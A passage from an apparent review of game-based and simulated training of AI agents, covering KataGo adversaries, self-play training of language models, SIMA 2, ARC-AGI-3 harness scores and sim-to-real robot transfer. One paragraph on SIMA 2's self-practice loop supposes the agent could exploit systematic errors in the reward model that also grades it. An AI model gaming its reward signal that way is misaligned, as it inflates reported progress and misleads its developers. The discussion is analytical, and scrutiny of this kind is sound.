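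They also tested agents from each stage of the competition. On the lock-and-return task, agents from the sixth stage scored 20% better than agents from the first. On the task of remembering box positions, first-stage agents did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, an agent's stage made little difference. Competition evidently selects for abilities that help agents win, and other abilities can disappear even as play becomes more sophisticated. Most tasks had three training runs and the differences between groups were small, so little more than that is certain.

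### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

Self-play can make an agent superhuman in ordinary play yet leave it vulnerable to much weaker opponents. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play as AlphaZero did, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the adversary.

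The adversary's most successful trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the adversary's games and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. The repairs gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won most of their games against each repaired program.

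KataGo had played millions of games against opponents that played like it, and such opponents rarely build or attack large rings. A league would help only if one of its members happened to discover this attack. The rock-paper-scissors result, where a growing store of strategies makes the mixture almost unbeatable, therefore carries over to Go only in principle. The store soon covers every strategy when there are three possible moves, but Go has so many strategies that it covers almost none of them.

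### From games to mathematics

Language models have given researchers new hope that competition can teach skills useful beyond the game. Earlier systems such as Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program to play Diplomacy, were built to do well at the game itself. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model on games and then tested it on mathematics and science questions.

They chose three text games: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with only three cards, and a negotiation in which players trade resources that they value differently. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and each side receives 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Because moving first is often an advantage, the method keeps a running average *b* of the results for each game and each side:

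new *b* = 0.95 × old *b* + 0.05 × result

The model then trains on each result minus *b*, the average result for the player in that position. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets little credit for moving first. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

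The main results are percentages averaged over eight benchmarks. The control models learned by imitating 25,000 winning games that a larger model had played against itself.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
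| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for all five models, and in a separate comparison it beat training against fixed opponents. Surprisingly, playing a few simple games helped with competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues think the model acquires habits in games and then applies them elsewhere. Using GPT-4.1 as a judge, they found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematical solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These figures show that the same habits occur in both places, but not that the model learned them from the games.

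A less exciting explanation is that the games draw out reasoning the model had already picked up in pretraining. The first three models in the table are "base" models, with little or no training in answering questions, and they gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and they gained 2 points or less. Base models can also be very sensitive to presentation. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a case where beginning the answer with "Okay" raised accuracy from 17.2% to 45.8%. (Under one form of prompt, however, such cues made Qwen models worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

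The baseline score is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base scores 73.4% on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. For the same model, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) report 65.8% in *Stratagem*, and Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) report 56.4% in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. This 17-point spread is more than three times the 4.8 points that self-play added on MATH500 in the original experiment.

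Feng and colleagues also re-ran SPIRAL's published code on this model. From their figures, the average over the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, less than half the original gain. About half of the improvement came from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. Scores on one set of competition problems did not change, and scores on another fell from 50% to 45%. This is a partial failure to replicate, but not a strong one, because Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, their competition scores appear to come from single attempts while Liu and colleagues averaged 32, and they mention about 30 GPU-hours of training while the original took about 200. Their own method reached 43.3%, but it also used GPT-4 to reward abstract and developing arguments, so the model did not learn from competition alone.

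Two later experiments help separate the effect of competing from the effect of studying games. Molfetta and colleagues trained separate game-playing programs by self-play on four board games, then converted the programs' searches into written comparisons of moves. Qwen3-4B-Base learned from these texts without playing any of the training games against an opponent. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. When the texts came from a simple rule-following program instead, the mathematics average still reached 33.9%, so more than three quarters of the gain did not depend on expert play. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve at mathematics, and Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched on, which started at 74.9%, barely improved.

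Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new games and checked each one by having a second model program it independently from the same description. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on examples of a larger model playing these games against itself raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. The same amount of material from SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, and ordinary reasoning exercises from the same larger model gave 60.8%. The model trained on the new games then gained another 2.4 points through self-play, reaching 64.9%.

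Nearly nine tenths of that improvement came from reading another model's reasoning, and exercises without games would have supplied most of it. Playing against a copy of itself still helped the model a little, in a subject unrelated to physical skill. This result is more consistent with interaction speeding up learning than with abstract ability depending on interaction. However, all these models are small, and tic-tac-toe is a very simple setting in which to look for general ability.

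## General agents trained across many games

AlphaZero trained a separate network for each of its three games, so the chess network could not play Go. AlphaStar could play only StarCraft II. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to train single agents to play many games, including games the agents have never seen. The researchers hope that practice in enough different worlds will produce skills that carry over to new ones. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents mostly lacked such skills.

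DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated games automatically by combining landscapes of ramps and platforms with simple goals, such as standing near a yellow pyramid or keeping an opponent in view. Agents in the last round of training each played about 700,000 different games. They could then make a reasonable attempt at games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

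In 2023 DeepMind followed this with AdA (adaptive agent), which trained in a larger version of XLand where objects could combine according to hidden rules. AdA had several tries at each new task and a memory that covered all of them, so it could discover a rule on one try and use it on the next without any change to its network. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it improved over repeated tries about as fast as people did. But XLand's worlds all contain much the same coloured shapes, so training there gives an agent no experience with things like trees or menus.

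### Two ways into Minecraft

People have posted an enormous number of videos of Minecraft, a commercial game in which players mine, craft and build in an open landscape. The videos show the screen but don't record which keys the player pressed. In 2022, OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) trained a network to infer the missing actions. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse, and the network learned from these recordings to identify the action between one frame and the next. Identifying a past action is easier than choosing what to do next, because the network can use later frames. OpenAI used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network to imitate the players.

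With further training by reinforcement learning, the network trained by imitation improved and eventually made a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of mining and crafting steps, in about 2.5% of its ten-minute games. A network that began reinforcement learning without imitation training earned almost no reward, because pressing keys at random would hardly ever have completed the first few steps of the chain.

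Voyager, built in 2023 by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft without training any network. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote a program to achieve it, read the error messages and rewrote the program until it worked. Voyager then saved the program in a library to reuse later. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents based on language models. But Voyager received the state of the game as text, and its programs could call ready-made functions for walking and mining, so GPT-4 never had to recognise a tree in an image or steer toward one.

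### How SIMA 2 turns video into key presses

Google DeepMind (2024) presented SIMA 1 as a shift from mastering individual games to following instructions in any game. According to *One Agent, Many Environments*, the agent learned by imitating recordings of human players in seven commercial games and four research environments. It acquired more than 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. But it learned language only from the descriptions attached to those recordings, so it understood few other words. It also couldn't write anything.

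SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025 and described in a paper that December, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite with further training. The larger Gemini Pro reasons better but is too slow for real-time play. SIMA 2 receives video frames and an instruction, then writes text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Because its actions are written as text, it can also write replies to the user or reasoning for its own use. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and went there.

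Most of the training data is recordings of people playing. Some players described their actions afterwards, but these descriptions may not match what they were trying to do. For example, someone who wandered into a cave by accident may label the recording "enter the cave". The SIMA Team therefore also had people play in pairs, with one giving live instructions and the other controlling the character, so that the instruction always came before the action.

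Recordings of this kind contain no reasoning and little conversation, so the SIMA Team used Gemini Pro to add both to a relatively small number of good recordings, based only on what the player could have seen at the time. They call the result "bridge data" because it connects language with action. It includes moments when the agent does nothing, which teach the agent to stand still once a task is complete. The team also included some of Gemini's original non-game data in training so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

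For the reinforcement learning that followed, people explored saved game states and suggested tasks. The developers removed tasks that a person couldn't finish in time. The agent earned rewards for completing tasks and for correctly answering questions about what it could see.

### Results in familiar games

SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *Valheim*, *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The tests used the same games but started from new saved states. When a game didn't reveal its internal state, a program looked for confirming text on the screen, or five people judged from a video whether the agent had succeeded. The text often had to stay visible for several seconds, which reduced accidental successes.

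SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives overall success rates of 31% for SIMA 1, 65% for SIMA 2 and 71% for people. By those figures, SIMA 2 closed 85% of the gap between SIMA 1 and people. The people had experience with the games, but in one set of measurements the SIMA Team gave them the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. Players often ran out of time because they weren't yet paying attention, the connection lagged or they fumbled with the controls. They did better without the limits. SiliconANGLE doesn't specify whether the 71% was measured with the limits, and a three-second limit tests reactions as much as understanding, so "close to human" fairly describes SIMA 2 only on short, timed tasks.

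SIMA 2 was close to human level at handling objects and interacting with things nearby. It was weaker at gathering resources, and weaker still at combat. Hunting a deer in *Valheim*, for example, usually requires crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly, then making split-second decisions if the deer runs. SIMA 2 also has trouble with long tasks, precise mouse movements and complicated scenes. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow it down. To compensate, the SIMA Team tried having Gemini Pro watch the recent video at intervals, keep a written summary and send SIMA 2 its next instruction. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

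### Games it had never played

A *held-out environment* is a world that developers keep out of training and use only to test whether an agent's skills generalise. The SIMA Team reported figures for SIMA 2 in two such environments, *ASKA* and MineDojo. *ASKA* is a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024. MineDojo is a set of Minecraft tasks, and the team tested the agent on 50 kinds of them, each from 15 starting configurations.

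In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds at least some of the time. In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object next to it. SIMA 2's average success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. On a sample of the tasks, new human players who were given written instructions on the controls and a first attempt at each task succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in *ASKA*.

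The SIMA Team describe SIMA 2 as "approaching" these beginners. The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* puts its success in the two games at 45 to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Beginners also learned their way around so quickly that after two or three tasks the SIMA Team no longer counted them as new to the game, whereas SIMA 2's network stays the same between tasks unless someone trains it further. When people failed, it was usually because they ran out of time, while the agent usually failed because it searched in the wrong places.

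Two less formal tests put SIMA 2 in worlds less like its training games. In the first, a person gave it instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, a dark, story-driven game about cleaning up a planet. The agent worked out from on-screen prompts that it had to hold down a mouse button to operate an unfamiliar suction tool. In the second, it found its way to landmarks in photorealistic streets and countryside produced by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds from a description or image.

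### What Gemini contributed, and what the games did

The SIMA Team also tested Gemini models that had no training on game actions. Despite considerable effort to find prompts that worked, Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and Pro on 7.0%. The models had relevant knowledge, such as what an axe is for, but could not reliably turn it into the right key presses at the right moment.

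Gemini without game training scored 3%, SIMA 1, which had game training but no Gemini, scored 31%, and SIMA 2, which had both, scored 65%. If the two contributions simply added together, SIMA 2 would have scored about 34%, so nearly half of its success seems to come from combining them. This estimate is crude, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and an extra game, SIMA 1 used pretrained image recognition, and the 3% covers only some of the tasks. Still, only a very large correction would make either Gemini or game training look sufficient by itself.

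The pretrained model seems to matter more in unfamiliar games. SIMA 1 had seen plenty of campfires but failed to find one in *ASKA*, where they look different, while SIMA 2 recognised one in the distance. SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game recordings are in English. The jump from two kinds of Minecraft task to 26 may owe a good deal to what people have written about Minecraft. SIMA 2's lead in *ASKA* is harder to explain that way, since the game was recent, which is partly why the SIMA Team chose it.

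An agent's game experience can come from records of other people's play or from its own attempts. Most of SIMA 2's came from other people's play. The results show that Gemini needed training on actions, but not how much of that training had to come from its own attempts, because the SIMA Team reports no success rates for the agent before reinforcement learning.

The SIMA Team also measured how the game training affected Gemini's other abilities. They reported each change as a percentage of Gemini's original score, so a 20% fall would take a score of 50 to 40.

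| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

SIMA 2 lost nearly a fifth of its science score, so the SIMA Team are being generous when they call these losses minor. They are right that the losses could have been much worse, since training a model only on actions can destroy its ability to hold a conversation. The text games in Liu and colleagues' experiment improved the models' mathematics, but those games gave them practice in written reasoning, while SIMA 2 was trained mostly to press keys.

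### Practising without human players

The clearest evidence about the agent's own experience comes from *ASKA*, after the first tests there. The SIMA Team set up a loop with three parts:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and proposes something that SIMA 2 can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.

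SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, and the loop repeats. Gemini, as the task setter, has the same role as Alice in Du and colleagues' experiments, except that it can also propose tasks it has encountered only in text. This gives it more tasks to choose from, but some may be impossible.

The SIMA Team first used a fixed set of tasks to separate the effect of practice from the effect of task choice. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold for success on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

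This is a large gain, but the same reward model provided the training signal and the final scores. The developers had adjusted its scoring rules to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos. If the reward model still made systematic errors, SIMA 2 could have learned to exploit them, and the graph would have shown the same gain.

A second experiment provides a better check, because whether the agent has built a shelter doesn't depend on a model's assessment of a video. The SIMA Team turned on the task setter, let the agent practise, and then had a person instruct it through the early stages of *ASKA*. The agent built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than SIMA 2 had without the practice. *ASKA*'s crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games, had been an obstacle until the task setter's tasks focused on it.

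The SIMA Team also ran the loop in Genie 3 worlds, training on city scenes and testing on natural ones. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the natural-scene tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. The same kind of reward model scored the attempts, and most tasks only required the agent to find its way to something.

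So by playing *ASKA*, SIMA 2 learned things it had not learned from Gemini's pretraining or from other games. This supports the speed claim only indirectly, because nobody compared the practice with an equal amount of new human recordings. Gemini also chose the tasks and judged the results, so its pretrained knowledge was involved at every step. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

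### Language models in games that wait

Many games, including *Pokémon*, don't require fast reactions, so a language model can spend a minute on each button press. In early 2025 Anthropic began a public broadcast of Claude playing *Pokémon Red*, with software that gave the model some information from the game's internal state as well as the screen image. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* later that spring after hundreds of hours, also with extra software. Since then the models have needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the same game using screenshots.

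Players have written thousands of pages of advice about *Pokémon*, and the models were presumably trained on a lot of it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to remove that advantage. It consists of 135 small turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People with no preparation solved all the games.

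The score depends on how many actions a player takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If the human benchmark is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%. At launch the benchmark was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard, and every leading model scored below 1%.

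| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a game. A language model chooses each move in a separate request. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The current Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, these features keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the history when it gets too long, according to ARC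 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The network is the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference between Astra's scores comes from memory. Astra's notes evidently leave out some of what it needs. Once it had the memory, how long it reasoned about each move mattered much less. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

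Some harnesses contain a person's understanding of the game. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness people had built specially for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra and its software can do together. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra's scores date from 3 September 2026. Strands Agents later claimed that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own software. If this vendor's figure is accurate, much of Opus 5's low official score is also due to the harness.

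Astra also learned the games quickly. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player in ten, but the result is still surprising for a system with no body. In the Standard harness, Astra kept track of each game in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

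This is strong evidence against the body claim but not against the interaction claim, because developers may have trained the leading models on similar puzzles with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first of these models developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra came later than Opus 5, so its developers may also have trained it on similar puzzles.

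ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out most of what made *ASKA* difficult. Its games always respond to an action in the same way, and the model can take as long as it needs to choose one. The comparison with SIMA 2 is imperfect because the Gemini models that scored 3% and 7% date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. On present evidence, though, a general language model can work out the rules of a simple new game without special training in games, while moving through a three-dimensional world in real time has so far required training on actions.

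## Simulators, learned world models and transfer to robots

Robots need training on actions too, but practising on hardware is slow, so many developers train a robot's policy in simulation and then copy it onto the robot. The policy's performance on the robot depends largely on the simulator's errors.

### How a simulator advances a scene

A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps, typically a few thousandths of a second long. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, describe three main routines, whose results go into an update of the whole scene:

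1. Rigid-body dynamics works out how everything would accelerate if nothing touched.
2. Collision detection finds surfaces that overlap or nearly touch, and records where they meet, which way they face and how far apart they are.
3. Contact dynamics calculates the forces that keep surfaces from passing through each other and resist sliding.
4. The simulator updates all velocities, then uses the new velocities to update all positions.

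For a step of length Δt, the calculation is

M × acceleration = τ + Jᵀf − c

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

Here *M* is the inertia of the robot and objects, *τ* the force from the motors, and *f* the contact forces, which *Jᵀ* converts into forces on the joints. The term *c* covers gravity and the effects of rotation. A ball falling at 3 metres per second moves 6 millimetres in a step of two thousandths of a second. It can therefore be 4 millimetres above a table at one step and 2 millimetres inside it at the next, and the contact force then has to push it out.

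Most of the difficulty in simulating robots comes from contact. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling one another and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform, which is far too much detail to simulate for a whole robot, so simulators use simple rules instead. Surfaces can push on each other only when they touch, and they never pull. Friction resists sliding up to a limit of μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ, the *friction coefficient*, depends on the materials. The surfaces stick until friction reaches that limit, and then they slide.

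Every contact is open, sticking or sliding, and each one affects the others. A hand that touches an object at ten points has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. *Computation*, part of the documentation for the widely used simulator MuJoCo, notes that finding the right combination is NP-hard in the standard form of the problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. MuJoCo solves an easier version, in which an object can't start to slide without also rising slightly off the surface. Its developers argue that real materials are a little soft and behave in much the same way. This argument is reasonable for a rubber fingertip but probably weaker for a steel peg in a steel hole.

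Beker and colleagues list lift-off and slow creep among the side effects of such simplifications. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), which compared the methods simulators use, found that some common approximations could make simulated behaviour much less realistic. Good contact dynamics also cannot make up for bad collision detection. In a comparison that Beker and colleagues cite, none of eight methods for generating contact points was right in every test. Newer simulators mainly improve speed. For example, Newton, which *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes as a joint project of NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, runs entirely on graphics processors.

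### The reality gap

The *reality gap* is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world that can make a simulator-trained policy fail on a robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) identifies many sources of the gap besides contact. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, but cloth and sponges deform, and a robot's own arm bends and vibrates under load. Simulated motors often deliver the requested torque at once, whereas real motors lag, gears have some play, and the available torque drops with the battery's voltage. Real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects and make errors that vary with distance and surface, while many simulators add the same random noise everywhere.

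Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected return in the simulator and on the robot. A policy can transfer well from a poor simulator if it doesn't rely on anything the simulator gets wrong, and badly from a good one if it has learned to exploit a small error. A small performance gap doesn't show that a policy works, since a policy that makes the robot fall over immediately in both simulation and reality has no gap.

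### Training on many wrong simulators

Developers can narrow the reality gap by measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match. *Domain randomization* accepts that the simulator will still be wrong, and trains the policy in many versions that are wrong in different ways. Let λ stand for physical parameters such as friction, mass and delay, *P* for the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and *J(π, λ)* for the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those parameters. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

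E[J(π, λ)], with λ drawn from P

Suppose a gripper has to lift a box that weighs 6 newtons by pressing on it with two fingers. If each finger presses with force *F*, friction can hold up to 2μF, so each finger must press with at least 3/μ newtons. A successful lift earns 10, and every newton of pressure costs 0.5 because squeezing may damage the box. The returns for three possible values of μ are:

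| Force per finger | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 newtons | −2 | −2 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 6 newtons | −3 | 7 | 7 | 3.7 |
| 10 newtons | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A policy trained in a simulator that always uses μ = 0.5 learns to press with 6 newtons. If the real value is 0.4, the grip needs 7.5 newtons and the box slips. A policy trained on all three values learns to press with 10 newtons, which lifts the real box even though 0.4 never came up in training. When μ really is 0.5, the extra force lowers the return by 2 points. Adding more extreme values wouldn't necessarily help. At μ = 0.1 the grip would need 30 newtons, and the penalty for that much force would exceed the reward for lifting the box, so the best policy would not lift such boxes.

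A policy with memory can do better than any policy that applies a fixed force. It can start with a gentle grip and tighten it when it detects that the box is slipping. Randomization encourages this behaviour, because a policy that works out which simulator it is in will get more reward.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Existing software worked out the solution, so the hand only had to carry out the moves by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

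Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with one simulator that matches measurements of the real hand. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

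Each row of results comes from ten trials on the real hand:

| Ranges used in training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Success at 15 face rotations | Success at 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, longest training | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, longest training | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

Very few positions of the cube need as many as 26 rotations. The 20% success rate is based on two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. The long sequence had 43 steps, including flips. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 20% chance of completing all of them would correspond to about 96% reliability per step.

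The best policy also trained for months, while the one with hand-chosen ranges trained for about two weeks. Akkaya and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of requested orientations. After the same amount of training, both policies averaged more than 40 successes in a row in simulation. On the real hand, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A policy's score in simulation is evidently a poor guide by itself to how it will do on hardware.

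Randomizing the images mattered even more. Without it, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. Randomization changed these errors to about 7 and 8 degrees. The policy also used its memory to adapt. In further simulated tests, it flipped the cube faster as a trial went on, then slowed down again when the experimenters erased its memory.

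### Walking and manipulation since 2025

Walking policies trained in simulation now work outdoors. *SSR* (2026) reports that a humanoid walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), another humanoid succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams. A third, in *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), completed four of five courses that combined different obstacles. All three policies ran on hardware without further training after simulation.

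Results for *manipulation*, the handling of objects, are more uneven. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports one of the best, an average success rate of 78.2% on six real-world tasks without any real-world demonstrations. Its policy for picking up and placing objects succeeded 96.8% of the time in simulation and 92.3% on the robot, compared with 93.2% and 71.5% for ordinary domain randomization.

*DEXTERA* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Three kinds of policy trained only in simulation had average success rates between 15.8% and 36.7% on real robots. Adding a limited number of physical demonstrations to the training raised the range to between 55.8% and 67.5%. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid on tasks that combine walking with handling objects. A pretrained robot model succeeded 43.3% of the time after further training on 100 simulated demonstrations, and 46.7% after training on 100 real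 ones. The simulated demonstrations were nearly as useful as the real ones, but both versions failed more than half the time.

Each team chose its own tasks, so these percentages don't precisely measure the difference between walking and manipulation, but there are good reasons to expect manipulation to transfer less well from simulation. For walking, the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately, and engineers can measure that in advance. A robot hand also handles objects whose weight, friction and softness may be unknown. Manipulation often requires more precision too, since many footholds are good enough for a step but a peg a few millimetres out of place won't go into its hole. Mistakes can also be harder to correct, because a walking robot can often recover from a stumble with its next step, while a hand that drops a cup may not get another try.

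Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth images transfer better from simulation to real robots than colour images do, because colour images are hard to render realistically. The humanoid that crossed the stepping stones used only depth images and its internal sensors.

Walking can still fail to transfer to a real robot when timing is critical. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies on a four-legged robot. Both succeeded in all five trials on flat ground, but on a course with raised platforms and a ramp, one succeeded in four of five trials and the other in none. The policy that failed was trained with no incentive to save energy. It spent about a quarter of the time with all four feet off the ground, which probably made it more sensitive to small timing errors.

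Robot manipulation researchers are working on the harder parts of the gap between simulation and reality. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) varies mass and friction, adds errors to the estimated positions of objects and delays the policy's observations. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) approximates touch by calculating distances between surfaces. This method needs little enough computation for large-scale training and was accurate enough for the trained policy to transfer to a five-fingered hand.

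The walking results show that a policy can learn a physical skill before it ever controls a physical robot. They don't contradict the claim that skill requires practice, because the policies practiced extensively, entirely in simulation.

### Learning the simulator as well

Engineers write the rules of a physics simulator by hand. A *world model* learns from recordings to predict what an environment will do after a given action. It can therefore capture effects that are hard to write as equations, provided that they appear in the recordings. An agent can learn inside one as follows:

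1. A network encodes an observation, such as a video frame, as a shorter list of numbers called a *latent state*.
2. Given that state and an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward.
3. The policy chooses another action based on the predicted state, and the model predicts again. Repeating this produces an imagined sequence.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its imagined sequences earn more reward.

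For the robot fetching a ball, the latent state might record that the ball is two metres away on the left. After the action "turn left", the model should predict a state with the ball straight ahead. The policy can practise thousands of such turns in the model without moving the robot.

Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to play Minecraft by first imitating human players and then practising entirely inside its world model. According to a later revision of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the world model learned from 2,500 hours of video from OpenAI's VPT project, with recorded key presses and mouse movements.

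The model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting latent states rather than every pixel, according to *World Models* (2026). It then learned the effects of a robot's actions from only 62 hours of robot recordings, with no task labels or rewards. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how a robot arm can use the model to plan in a new environment, by searching for actions whose predicted result matches a given subgoal.

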